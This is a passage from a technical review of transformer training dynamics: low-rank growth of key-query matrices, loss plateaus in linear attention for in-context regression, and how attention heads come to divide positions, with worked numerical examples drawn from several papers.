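| Small vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | Adam, 0.0001; SGD, 0.3 | 500 | Rises, but less than on ImageNet |
| Small vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | Adam, 0.0001; SGD, 0.3 | 500 | Rises gradually |
| ViT-Base/16 | ImageNet | Adam, 0.003 | 360 | Rises more visibly than on CIFAR-10 |
| GPT-2 | Wikitext-103 | Adam, 0.0003 | 3 | Rises gradually and stays small |

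Boix-Adserà and colleagues plotted the stable ranks without listing the values. For CIFAR-10, they also plotted the singular values of the change in the key-query matrices of randomly chosen heads, which fell off much faster than those of the initial matrices. The runs had no weight decay, so the low rank cannot come from an explicit penalty on the weights. They compare the result to LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method that adds a trained low-rank matrix to a model's existing weights, though LoRA imposes the low rank that emerged here in training.

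The stable-rank curves rise gradually, with no discrete steps. However, each curve averages over all the heads in a layer, which could obscure steps. If eight heads each gained a direction at a different time, the average would rise by about one eighth at a time. Even for a single head, the stable rank would rise smoothly from 1 to 2 as the second singular value grew to match the first.

Gradual growth in rank is weak evidence for the theory on its own, because any series of updates in varying directions tends to raise the rank of the total change, whether or not training passes near saddle points. The low stable rank is more informative, but it does not show how training added the directions.

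Better evidence comes from tracking individual eigenvalues of the change in one randomly chosen head, in the second layer of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Boix-Adserà and colleagues report incremental growth at every initialisation scale they tried, and it was clearer at smaller scales. They did not check whether each eigenvalue's rise coincided with a drop in the loss.

### Low rank as a preference of the end state

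Low rank could instead be a property of the solution that training approaches, regardless of the path. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (Sheen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies an attention head that has a fixed readout and learns to select the most useful token in each sequence. As in the max-margin results of Tarzanagh and colleagues, the attention weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge.

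When the key and query matrices are merged into one, training approaches the direction of the matrix that meets the max-margin constraints with the smallest Frobenius norm. Sheen and colleagues proved that training separate key and query matrices instead minimises the nuclear norm of their product, the sum of the product's singular values.

The difference comes from how the sum of squared weights grows with each singular value $\sigma$ of the product. With separate key and query matrices, the sum is smallest when each contributes $\sqrt{\sigma}$, which gives $2\sigma$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for a merged matrix. A quadratic penalty favours many small singular values, while a linear penalty favours putting everything into the most effective direction.

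In a simple example, the key-query matrix is diagonal with entries $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and the selected token's score exceeds the only other token's by $\beta_1 + 0.8\beta_2$. Among the matrices that make this difference 1, the one with the smallest Frobenius norm has entries of about (0.61, 0.49) and rank 2, while the one with the smallest nuclear norm has entries (1, 0) and rank 1.

The solution of Sheen and colleagues also describes how the matrix changes during training in this example. Let $\phi$ be the accumulated gradient signal. If keys and queries are merged into one matrix that starts at zero, its entries are proportional to $\phi$ and $0.8\phi$, so their ratio stays fixed. If keys and queries are separate, the entries are proportional to $\sinh\phi$ and $\sinh(0.8\phi)$. The second entry is then 80 per cent of the first at the beginning but only about 14 per cent when $\phi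 = 10$, and the stable rank falls from 1.64 to 1.02. In a theory of stepwise growth, the stable rank would start near 1 and rise.

Both theories rely on each weight growing in proportion to its partner, but they apply under different conditions. Sheen and colleagues need the product of keys and queries to start at zero, though the individual weights can be large. Their exponential loss has no finite minimum, which rules out the resting points that Boix-Adserà and colleagues require, so the two theorems cannot describe the same training run.

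The nuclear-norm result also depends on restrictive assumptions. All the tokens in a sequence except the best one must be equally useful, and the initial loss must be low enough. The proof assumes that the direction of the weights converges. It also requires keys and queries to have at least as many dimensions as the embeddings, but those in the small vision transformer had a quarter as many.

For matrices that are not diagonal, Sheen and colleagues add strong conditions on the data. The selected tokens of different sequences must be orthogonal, as must their queries, and each query must be parallel to its own selected token. Every sequence then needs its own direction, so $n$ training sequences lead to a matrix of rank $n$. This matrix is also the one with the smallest Frobenius norm. The preference for low rank therefore shows only in the diagonal theorem, and the paper includes no experiments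 to test it more widely.

### Full-rank weights with a low-rank change

Sheen and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained transformer weights tend to have low rank. Yu and Wu (2023), in *Compressing Transformers*, found the opposite in DeiT-B, a vision transformer. They counted the dimensions needed to keep 90 per cent of the energy, a measure of total strength, in a layer's weights and outputs. The weights needed more dimensions than the outputs, and Yu and Wu describe the weights as nearly full rank. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports the same contrast between weights and outputs in language models.

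For attention, Yu and Wu measured a layer's query, key and value weights stacked into one matrix. Each head's key-query matrix could still have low rank, because different heads can use different directions. Trained weights could also have full rank after only a low-rank change, since the initial weights may already have had full rank, as Boix-Adserà and colleagues point out.

The stable ranks of the trained matrix and of its change from initialization can move in opposite directions. Suppose a random initial matrix has a stable rank of 41 and a largest singular value of 1, and training adds a direction of strength 3, orthogonal to the existing ones. The change then has a stable rank of 1, while the stable rank of the trained matrix drops from 41 to $(41+9)/9 \approx 5.6$. A second new direction of strength 3 raises the stable rank of the change to 2 and that of the trained matrix to 6.6.

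*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports a drop of this kind during language training, when the stable rank of the attention weight matrices fell sharply at first and then levelled off. This is consistent with either a strong low-rank change to random weights or a preference for low-rank solutions. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) found that the stable rank of query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training. In its attention-only models, the stable rank of the output matrix kept rising for much longer.

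A settled stable rank makes it unlikely that strong new directions were still being added to the queries and keys, but weaker ones could have gone unnoticed. In the example with one added direction, another direction of strength 1 would raise the stable rank of the full matrix only from 5.6 to 5.7.

The data also affect the rank. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) proves that low-rank inputs allow low-rank attention matrices, whereas high-rank inputs, which it associates with text and images, lead to matrices that are hard to compress. Its compressed version of Chronos, a time-series model, used 81.4 per cent less memory without losing predictive performance. A low-rank key-query matrix may therefore result from low-rank inputs as well as from gradient descent.

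### Measurements that could separate the explanations

Tracking the singular values of $\Delta W$ in individual heads at closely spaced checkpoints, together with the loss, would test the two theories better than comparing merged and separate key-query matrices. Both theories trace low rank to the multiplication of keys and queries, so that comparison alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

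If rank grows in steps, each new singular value should rise roughly exponentially from a small size and then level off, and the loss should drop as that singular value becomes large. The waiting times should also be proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the initial weights, so reducing $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 should double them.

If the low rank arises because training converges toward low-rank solutions, the leading singular values should keep growing after the loss has almost stopped falling, while the weaker ones shrink relative to them. The stable rank of the change in the weights would then decline late in training. Both patterns could also occur in the same run, with directions being added one by one at first and the strongest growing faster than the rest later, so measurements would have to continue well beyond the last visible drop in the loss.

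## Linear attention: how key-query parametrisation sets the number of stages

Without the softmax, the height and length of each plateau in the loss can be derived in a short calculation. Zhang and colleagues do this for one layer of linear attention in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*. The loss drops once during training when the keys and queries are merged into a single matrix, but once for every input dimension when they are separate and have rank one.

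### A regression problem in every sequence

In-context learning means solving a new problem from examples in the input, without changing any weights. In-context linear regression gives the model $N$ examples $(x_n, y_n)$ and a query $x_q$ in each sequence, and the model has to predict $y_q$. The outputs follow $y = w^\top x$, where $w$ is a hidden vector that differs from sequence to sequence.

Suppose the input (1, 0) has output 2 and the input (0, 1) has output −1. Then $w = (2, -1)$, and the answer for the query (3, 1) is 5. A linear attention head can compute this by giving each example the score $x_q^\top W x_n$, where $W$ is the key-query matrix, multiplying the score by $y_n$ and a value weight $v$, and averaging over the examples. With $v = 1$ and $W = 2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, the scores are 6 and 2, and the output is $(6\cdot 2 - 2\cdot 1)/2 = 5$.

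For several heads, the prediction is

$$\hat y_q = \sum_h v_h\, x_q^\top W_h\, \beta, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n y_n x_n$$

The vector $\beta$ equals $w$ multiplied by the covariance of the inputs in the context, so the heads have to undo that multiplication. In the example, the covariance is $I/2$ and its inverse is $W = 2I$.

Zhang and colleagues draw the inputs from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Lambda$, and the entries of $w$ from a standard Gaussian. The eigenvectors of $\Lambda$ are the principal directions of the input, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2 > \dots$ are the variances along them. This formula omits some entries of the value and key-query matrices. Zhang and colleagues initialise the omitted entries that could affect the prediction to zero, and prove that they stay zero.

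### One drop with a merged matrix

The prediction is a weighted sum of products between an entry of $x_q$ and an entry of $\beta$. For inputs with $D$ dimensions there are $D^2$ such products, each cubic in the data because it multiplies entries of $x_q$ and $x_n$ by $y_n$. A two-layer linear network that takes these products as inputs computes the same function, with each head as a hidden unit, the entries of $W_h$ as its first-layer weights and $v_h$ as its second-layer weight. The two models therefore train identically from any starting weights and with any optimiser.

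This network has only two kinds of fixed point, where the gradient is zero. Either all the weights are zero or the loss is at its global minimum. Training from small weights therefore has one saddle to escape, and the loss drops once. If $\Lambda = I$ and the starting weights are very small, the prediction at time $t$ is $\sigma(t)\,\beta^\top x_q$, with

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt D\,t}}{\left(1+\frac{1+D}{N}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt D\,t}-1\right)+\sqrt D/w_0^2}$$

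where $w_0$ is the initial size of a layer's weights. This is the S-shaped curve of the two-weight toy problem.

With unequal variances, the key-query matrices change shape as well as size. During the plateau they grow in proportion to $\Lambda^2$, so for variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entry for the highest-variance direction is 16 times the entry for the lowest-variance direction. With long contexts, the final matrix is proportional to $\Lambda^{-1}$, so the entry for the lowest-variance direction is four times the entry for the highest-variance direction. This reversal happens without another plateau because, once the value weights are large, fitting the key-query matrices is ordinary linear regression, which has no saddle points. The heads do not specialise, and their key-query matrices stay nearly parallel throughout training, differing mainly in scale.

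### One drop per direction with separate keys and queries

If keys and queries have rank one, each head has a single query vector $q_h$ and a single key vector $k_h$, and it contributes $v_h\,(q_h^\top x_q)(k_h^\top \beta)$ to the prediction. Each head can handle only one principal direction correctly. To learn another direction, the model needs the value, key and query of a new head to grow from their small initial sizes.

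This creates many more fixed points. For any subset of the principal directions, weights that fit those directions and ignore the others can have a gradient of zero. If we count fixed points that compute the same function as one, there are $2^D$ of them, or 16 when $D = 4$. Training from small starting weights visits only $D+1$ of these, fitting no directions at first, then the widest, then the two widest, and so on.

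The order comes from the early growth of the keys and queries. If $v_h$ is positive, their matching components along direction $d$ grow like $\exp(\lambda_d^2\int v_h\,dt)$. When the component along the 0.4 direction has grown a hundredfold, the one along the 0.3 direction has grown about thirteenfold. Smaller starting weights allow more growth before the loss changes, so they separate the directions more cleanly.

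The value, key and query of a head keep nearly equal lengths, for the same reason that $u^2 - v^2$ stays constant in the toy problem. Once the key and query line up with a direction of variance $\lambda$, one number $v$ therefore describes the whole head. In suitable units of time it follows

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 - \lambda^3\left(1+\frac{1+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda}{N}\right)v^5$$

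where $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances. While $v$ is small only the first term matters, and escape from a starting value $v_0$ takes about $1/(\lambda^2 v_0)$. For the four variances in the example, $1/\lambda^2$ is 6.25, 11.1, 25 and 100. The value of $v_0$ for a later head is its size when its own plateau begins, which depends on the random starting weights and on everything learned before. Later drops therefore vary more in their timing from run to run.

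The merged model escapes its initial plateau after a time of about $\ln(1/w_0)/\lVert\Lambda^2\rVert_F$. With these variances and starting weights of 0.01, that is roughly 24 units, compared with 625 for the first plateau of the separate model. With starting weights of 0.001, the times rise to 37 and 6,250. As in the feedforward networks of Rawal and DeWeese, a third small factor makes the plateau far longer.

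Zhang and colleagues prove that the fixed points exist, but not that training visits them in this order. They support the order with an approximation for small weights, an assumed form for the weights during each stage, and simulations. In four dimensions, the simulated value weights followed the reduced equation closely.

### The loss on each plateau

After the model has learned $m$ directions, its loss is

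$$L_m = \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda) - \sum_{d=1}^{m}\lambda_d\left(1+\frac{1+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda_d}{N}\right)^{-1}$$

In a long context, each drop equals the variance of the direction learned. The table applies the formula to the four variances above. The last column gives the long-context prediction for $w = (2,-1,3,1)$ and the query (1, 1, 1, 1), with the principal directions as the coordinate axes. The correct answer is 5.

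| Directions learned | Loss, long context | Loss, $N=31$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 5 |

On each plateau the model performs principal component regression, which fits outputs using only the directions in which the inputs vary most. Adding a direction lowers the average loss but can make a particular answer worse, as the second direction does here.

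For $N = 31$, the attention layer's final loss is 0.14, even though the examples contain no noise and least squares could recover $w$ exactly from any 31 of them. The loss remains because the layer applies the same matrix to every sequence, while the covariance of the inputs varies a little from one context to the next.

Language models train on predictions at every position, so their contexts vary in length. The formula still holds if $1/N$ is replaced by its average. For lengths spread evenly from 1 to 31, the average is 0.13, so the plateaus occur where they would with a fixed context of about 7.7 examples.

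Stages do not require distinct variances. With variances of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, some runs still showed a plateau between learning two directions of equal variance, while others skipped it. The plateau occurred because the heads that learned the two directions had started from different random weights.

### Why higher rank removes plateaus

Heads in real transformers have keys and queries of rank $R$ well above one. In this model, such a head has $R$ pairs of key and query vectors that share a single value weight. Learning of the first pair is delayed until the value weight grows. The next pair in the same head starts with a large value weight, so only its key and query are small and the delay becomes logarithmic.

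Suppose a head trained on long contexts has learned the direction with variance 0.4, which brings its value weight to about 1.36. A second key-query pair in that head, starting at 0.01, takes about 38 units of time to grow a hundredfold along the direction with variance 0.3. A new head starting at 0.01 would take about 1,100 units.

Long plateaus therefore occur only when learning the next direction requires a new head, which happens when the number of directions already learned is 0, $R$, $2R$ and so on. (Zhang and colleagues write that this number "divides" $R$, but in their runs it is a multiple of $R$.) With eight input dimensions, rank 1 produced eight long plateaus, rank 2 produced four (after 0, 2, 4 and 6 directions), and rank 4 produced two (after 0 and 4). At rank 8, one head can learn every direction, so only the initial plateau should remain long, much as in the merged model.

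In practice, the ranks of a layer's heads usually add up to the embedding dimension, so the number of long plateaus would equal the number of heads. Runs with eight heads and 32 or 64 input dimensions gave similar but noisier loss curves.

This result implies that, in experiments that track rank, a smooth loss curve does not rule out stepwise growth, because a head's key-query matrix can gain several directions in quick succession without a long plateau before each. In the theorem for diagonal weights, learning one direction does not shorten the plateau before the next, because each key-query entry acts through its own products.

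### The same contrast with a softmax

Zhang and colleagues repeated the four-dimensional experiments with a softmax. The loss dropped abruptly once in each of six runs with a merged key-query matrix, and several times, with slower phases between drops, in six runs with separate rank-one keys and queries. The difference in the number of stages therefore does not depend on removing the softmax.

These runs provide less evidence about sharp attention patterns. While a head's scores are small, $e^s \approx 1+s$, so the softmax weights are nearly linear in the scores. Every head still on a plateau has scores this small. Gaussian inputs also make softmax attention resemble linear attention as the context grows. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses this resemblance to prove that a softmax layer trained on in-context regression comes arbitrarily close to the lowest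 possible error if its starting weights are small enough and the context is long enough. Competition between a few tokens for most of the attention, which drives scan and snap, matters little in such a task.

### Which products have to leave zero

Merging keys and queries does not always leave a single drop. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, used a merged key-query matrix and still found stages. Their outputs $y$ are vectors, so the value weight is a matrix. Each principal direction then has its own product of a value entry $p$ and a key-query entry $q$. If the two start equal, the product $a = pq$ follows

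$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2\lambda^2 a\,(1 - a/a_\infty)$$

where $a_\infty$ is its final value and the unit of time absorbs the learning rate and the number of tasks. With the same four variances, a long context and starting products of 0.0001, the directions are half learned at times 32, 58, 135 and 576. The solution is exact only under strong assumptions. The matrices that generate the outputs must share their eigenvectors with the input covariance, and so must the model's own weights.

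At the other extreme, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, fix the value matrix and train only a merged key-query matrix. No trained weight multiplies another, so each component of the weights approaches its final value exponentially, and the loss has no saddle points to slow training.

| Model | What has to grow together | Long plateaus | Wait from starting size $\varepsilon$ |
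|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values, merged matrix (Bai and Huang) | Nothing | None | None |
| One value weight per head, merged matrix (Zhang and colleagues) | Value weight and whole matrix | One | About $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Value matrix, merged matrix (Mainali and Teixeira) | One pair of weights per direction | Up to one per direction | About $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Separate keys and queries of rank one (Zhang and colleagues) | Value, key and query of each head | One per direction | About $1/\varepsilon$ |

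*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) places such results in a common framework for two-layer models. Units stay dormant until one grows large enough to affect the output, and then all the active units settle before the next one joins. As before, the waiting time depends on how many small weights are multiplied together. The framework reproduces the order in which linear attention learns principal components. However, the proof that it matches gradient flow covers only diagonal linear networks, in the limit of very small starting weights.

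The stages also depend on training with gradient descent. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed the same linear attention model under a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser that gives every direction of a weight update equal strength. With this optimiser, the heads learned all at once instead of one by one.

### How the mix of tasks changes the plateau

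So far $w$ has had equal variance in every direction. For a general covariance $\Omega$ of $w$, the weight updates at the start of training are proportional to $\Lambda\,\Omega\,\Lambda$. If $\Lambda$ and $\Omega$ share their eigenvectors, a direction with input variance $\lambda$ and task variance $\omega$ grows at a rate set by $\lambda^2\omega$. A direction with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\omega = 20$ would grow faster than one with $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\omega = 1$.

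Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, studied the case where only the tasks vary in this way. The inputs have equal variance in every direction, and $w$ comes from one of two families with equal probability. The two families use overlapping sets of directions. A shared direction has twice the variance of an unshared one because both families use it, so it grows first. Its growth raises the value weight, which lets the unshared directions follow quickly.

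Kwon and colleagues compare this with a single family that uses all the same directions equally. For small starting weights, the ratio of the two plateau lengths is approximately

$$\frac{1+\kappa}{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the fraction of directions that the families share. With 4 of 12 directions shared, the plateau is about 15 per cent shorter. The largest possible saving is about 17 per cent, and with no overlap there is none. The calculation assumes an approximate power law between the growth of shared and unshared directions, but simulations of the equations agreed well with it.

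This speed-up comes from the unequal variances of $w$, not from diversity itself. In the long-context equations only the covariance of $w$ matters, so a single family with the same unequal variances would train just as fast. The theory explains why shared structure shortens the plateau, but any other source of unequal variances could also shorten it.

Kwon and colleagues trained a small six-layer GPT-2 model on a mixture of ten-dimensional regression and a sparse version that used only five of the dimensions. As predicted, the loss on the sparse task fell first, and the loss on the full task followed shortly after. They also showed that a model trained on several task families could solve tasks that combined the families' directions in new ways, but its error rose as tasks moved outside the directions covered in training.

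These results assume an endless supply of new tasks. If the supply is limited, a model can memorise them instead. Bai and Huang trained their ten-dimensional model on sequences that each had their own $w$. With 10 training sequences, the training loss fell almost to zero while the test loss rose, but with 100, the test loss fell steadily. Zhang and colleagues gave some of their training sequences the same fixed $w$. The merged model learned partly by memorising that $w$, and the more sequences shared it, the lower the training loss was after the first drop.

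### Does input variance order learning in text?

The nearest equivalent in text is probably token frequency. If every token had its own fixed coordinate, the average of $xx^\top$ would be a diagonal matrix of token frequencies, and a frequent token would act like a direction of high variance. In many languages the frequency of the $r$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/r$. The factor $1/\lambda^2$ would then grow like $r^2$, so the wait for the hundredth word would be 10,000 times longer than for the first, other things being equal. The waits for the hundredth word and the next would differ by only about 2 per cent, so most of the separate drops would merge into a smooth curve.

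Frequent tokens also come first in scan and snap and in *Focus and Dilution*, though through different mechanisms. The comparison with regression is loose because real embeddings and their variances change during training, and because a direction can vary widely without helping to predict the next token. In the regression model such a direction has $\omega = 0$, and the heads never learn it.

Experiments on text better support a different order. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) analyses factored attention, in which attention depends only on position, and finds that it learns relationships between pairs of tokens before relationships among more tokens. The experiments include models trained on TinyStories. This order also runs from simple to complex, but it depends on how many tokens interact, and pairwise relationships can lie along directions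 of high or low variance.

Mainali and Teixeira looked for stages in the weights of attention-only models with one to four layers. They tracked the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's normalised singular values, and recomputed it after removing the components they assumed had converged first. In models with at least two layers, these curves dipped around the time in-context learning appeared, especially for key-query matrices. In the one-layer model, which did not learn the task, the effective rank of the value-output matrix rose steadily instead. The dips suggest that training strengthened some directions before others, but they do not show that the inputs varied most along the earlier directions. Testing that would require comparing each head's singular vectors with the covariance of its input vectors.

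## How several heads come to divide positions between them

In linear attention, a long plateau ends when a new head starts to contribute. A softmax head must also learn which positions to read. All the heads in a layer receive nearly the same gradients at the start of training, so it is not obvious why they end up reading different positions. The simplest case has one head and one useful position.

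### How long one head takes to find one position

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a head that reads $T$ random tokens, each a vector with $d$ entries. The target is a fixed matrix times the last token, so the other tokens are noise. The head has one free attention score per position and one value-output matrix, all starting at zero.

Two numbers then describe the whole of training. The first is the gap $g$ between the useful position's score and the others. The second is the strength $w$ of the target matrix within the value-output matrix, which has to grow from 0 to about $\sqrt d$. Near the start they follow

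$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \lambda(1+g), \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} \approx \lambda w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{B}{\sqrt d\,T}$$

where $B$ is the number of copies of the useful token in each sequence, normally 1. As in the earlier models where values learn first, the matrix moves before the gap, and then each speeds up the other.

If training starts at zero, the two-weight toy problem stays there, but this model does not, because uniform attention already puts a weight of $1/T$ on the useful token. The plateau comes from spreading attention over all $T$ tokens, not from small initial weights.

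From these equations, Zucchet and colleagues estimate that the loss falls by a fraction $\varepsilon$ after a time of about $\frac{1}{2\lambda}\ln(2\varepsilon/\lambda)$. For $T=512$, $d=64$ and a fall of 80 per cent, that is about 18,000 units. The power law they fitted to simulations, $1.51\,T^{0.99}B^{-0.99}d^{0.49}$, gives about 5,600. The estimate has the right dependence on $T$ and $d$, apart from the logarithm, but it is too long because it assumes that attention on the useful token grows like $1+g$, when it actually grows like $e^g$. Using $e^g$ gives $g = w^2/2$, much like the joint law in *JoMA*, and the time becomes $\sqrt{\pi/2}/\lambda$, or about 5,100 units. After 4,096 units, attention on the useful token has risen only from 0.20 to 0.44 per cent, and the loss has fallen by about 0.1 per cent.

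Repetition shortens the wait in two ways. The first is repetition within the context, where doubling the number of copies halves the wait. The second is repetition across sequences, where one particular vector fills the useful position with probability $p$. The model learns the matrix faster in that vector's direction, which raises attention to the position and so speeds up learning in the other directions too. This divides the wait by $\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}$, or about 2.1 for $d=64$ and $p=0.25$. The advantage is temporary, because the model takes longer to finish learning the less frequent directions.

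Zucchet and colleagues also measured the plateau in ordinary transformers without layer normalisation. In most of these runs the useful position changed from sequence to sequence, and an extra input feature marked it.

| Model | Exponent of dimension $d$ | Exponent of length $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, without the logarithm | 0.5 | 1 |
| Simulated toy model | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 |
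| One layer, one head, plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| Transformer, Adam, useful position fixed | 1.21 to 1.22 | 0.29 to 0.30 |

The theory correctly predicts that longer sequences and larger vectors delay learning, but its exponents do not match those of the two-layer model. Doubling the sequence length doubles the plateau in the theory but multiplies it by 1.74 in the model. Doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12 per cent, although Zucchet and colleagues did not retune the learning rate for each size.

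### When the useful token moves

Learning a free score for each position does not help if the useful token can appear anywhere. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) studies a head that has to recognise the token by its content. The useful token comes from a distribution centred on a multiple of a hidden direction $k^\star$, while the others have mean zero. The target output is the useful token's component along a second hidden direction $v^\star$, plus noise. The head has to learn both directions with a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$.

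A linear model with fixed weights for each position removes only about 5 per cent of the avoidable error on this task when there are ten equally likely positions and the tokens have the variance that Marion and colleagues use. The attention head can approach the lowest possible error when the dimension is much larger than the number of tokens.

Marion and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small enough steps finds the two directions, up to a shared change of sign, from almost any start where $k$ is perpendicular to $v$ and $v^\star$, and $v$ is perpendicular to $k^\star$. Choosing such a start requires knowing $k^\star$ and $v^\star$, but random vectors in high dimensions nearly satisfy these conditions. In experiments with 400 dimensions and ten tokens, training from random starts also found both directions when the factor multiplying the scores shrank over time, but did not do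 so consistently when the factor was constant. Here too the values came first, with the value vector lining up much faster than the key vector.

The proof replaces the softmax with the error function, applied to each score separately, so tokens do not compete for a fixed total of attention. The theorem therefore establishes what the head learns to attend to, but not how softmax attention concentrates on it.

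### Three heads and twelve positions

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies several heads on a task with more than one useful group of positions to attend to. The next token depends on the previous 12, split into three groups of four. To get the logits, the model has to average the tokens in each group, multiply each average by that group's own matrix, and add the results. The nearest group's matrix is 1.7 times as large as the middle group's, which is 1.7 times as large as the furthest group's, so nearer groups have more influence on the next token.

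They trained a one-layer transformer with three heads on 9,000 sequences from a vocabulary of 50 tokens.

| Training step | What the heads read |
|---|---|
| 0 | All positions evenly |
| 60 | All three heads read the most important group, with some attention left on the second |
| 300 | One head reads the second group, and two still read the first |
| 1,000 | Each head reads a different group |

Yüksel and colleagues call the shared phase competitive and the later one cooperative. To check what the model could do at each stage, they trained other transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions first came close to those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token, then the 12-token. Each stage therefore added a group's attention pattern together with the matrix that uses it.

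The most important group was also the nearest, so nearness could have explained the order of the stages. When Yüksel and colleagues made the furthest group the most important instead, the stages still followed importance and were generally easier to see. Stages also appeared with plain stochastic gradient descent, without weight decay and in two-layer models.

The task does not require each head to attend to its own group of positions. Suppose the logits are $M_1x_1+M_2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the tokens at two positions. One head could split its attention 2/3 to 1/3 and use the matrix $2M_1-M_2$, while another splits 1/3 to 2/3 and uses $2M_2-M_1$. Their outputs would still add up to $M_1x_1+M_2x_2$. With separate groups, training still ended with one group per head, so the explanation must lie in the path of training.

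### Why the heads share a pattern first

For their theory, Yüksel and colleagues turn the task into regression with squared error. Each group is a single position, and the attention scores depend only on position. Let $a_{kt}$ be head $k$'s attention on position $t$, $V_k$ its value-output matrix, and $M_t$ the matrix that the target applies at position $t$, which is zero at useless positions. If the tokens are independent and their entries are uncorrelated with equal variance, the loss becomes

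$$L = \frac12\sum_t \Big\lVert M_t - \sum_k a_{kt}V_k\Big\rVert_F^2 + \text{constant}$$

The matrices $M_t$, stacked by position, form a three-dimensional array, or tensor. Each head contributes the product of one matrix and one list of attention weights. Training therefore amounts to tensor factorisation, which approximates a tensor by a sum of such products.

The formula shows why heads with the same pattern should all choose the most important position. Let there be two useful positions with orthogonal matrices of size $m_1=2$ and $m_2=1$, and let every head put a share $a$ of its attention on the first and the rest on the second. With the best possible value-output matrices, the heads remove this much squared error:

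$$\frac{a^2m_1^2+(1-a)^2m_2^2}{a^2+(1-a)^2}$$

An even split removes 2.5 and full attention on the first position removes 4. No other shared pattern does better.

Early training moves in that direction. When training starts with even attention and zero matrices, the attention on each position at first changes in proportion to that position's squared importance minus the average squared importance over all positions. In one of their simulations, three of the 40 positions have importances of 2.89, 1.7 and 1, and the rest have zero. The initial gains in attention on those three positions have a ratio of about 11.6 to 3.7 to 1.

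Yüksel and colleagues prove that identical heads end up with all their attention on the most important position, and that each head supplies an equal share of that position's target matrix. The theorem requires that the target matrices be orthogonal and of distinct sizes, and that the starting attention and value-output matrices favour the most important position at least as much as any other. Uniform attention and zero value-output matrices meet this last condition because they favour all positions equally.

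A second theorem covers heads that start almost identical. If they start within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a common state, then for at least a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ they stay within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the path identical heads would follow. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles this minimum time. The theorem does not predict when the heads will separate.

### How one head leaves

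After the shared phase, the error at the first position is gone. Softmax still leaves each head a little attention on other positions, without which its scores would receive no gradient. Suppose one head puts a small share $\varepsilon$ on the second position. Its value-output matrix begins to include some of $M_2$, which helps slightly at the second position. But the head applies the same matrix to the first position, where the $M_2$ component adds an error. The other heads cancel that error by adding a negative multiple of $M_2$ to their own matrices. The head that began using $M_2$ can then use it more strongly and gradually move its attention to the second position.

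With two heads, the cancellation can be exact at every degree of separation:

| Departing head's attention on position 2 | Departing head's matrix | Remaining head's matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10M_2$ | $M_1-9M_2$ |
| 0.25 | $4M_2$ | $M_1-3M_2$ |
| 0.5 | $2M_2$ | $M_1-M_2$ |
| 1 | $M_2$ | $M_1$ |

In every row, the departing head gives the rest of its attention to position 1, and the predictions are perfect. So a head can put 90 per cent of its attention on position 1 and still be the only source of information about position 2. Its attention pattern alone would not reveal this.

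The wait before the heads separate depends on how much attention the shared phase leaves for positions other than the first. If the remaining heads adjust quickly, the equations imply a wait of roughly $0.89/(m_2\varepsilon)$ for small $\varepsilon$. Halving the leftover attention doubles the wait, so heads that focus more sharply on the first position take longer to separate. In the 40-position simulation, Yüksel and colleagues place the start of the second stage at time 25 and the start of the third at time 300.

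They prove that the departing head eventually gives all its attention to the second position and learns exactly $M_2$. The proof needs several conditions beyond those on the data:

- The remaining heads adjust their value-output matrices instantly. This is an approximation, though it closely matched the full simulation.
- The departing head favours the second position at least as much as any other position still to be learned, in both its attention and its matrix.
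- It has some attention on at least one position beyond the first two.
- Its matrix already contains enough of $M_2$ to bring the loss below the plateau.
- Its attention never returns entirely to the first position.

A small leftover share of attention is enough to produce the starting conditions, because the matrix changes much faster than the attention. The last condition is harder to accept, since it concerns the whole future of training and Yüksel and colleagues assume it without proof. The theorem also gives no rate for the final separation, which is driven by the attention left on other positions. That attention fades as training proceeds. Another theorem extends the argument to later heads leaving one at a time.

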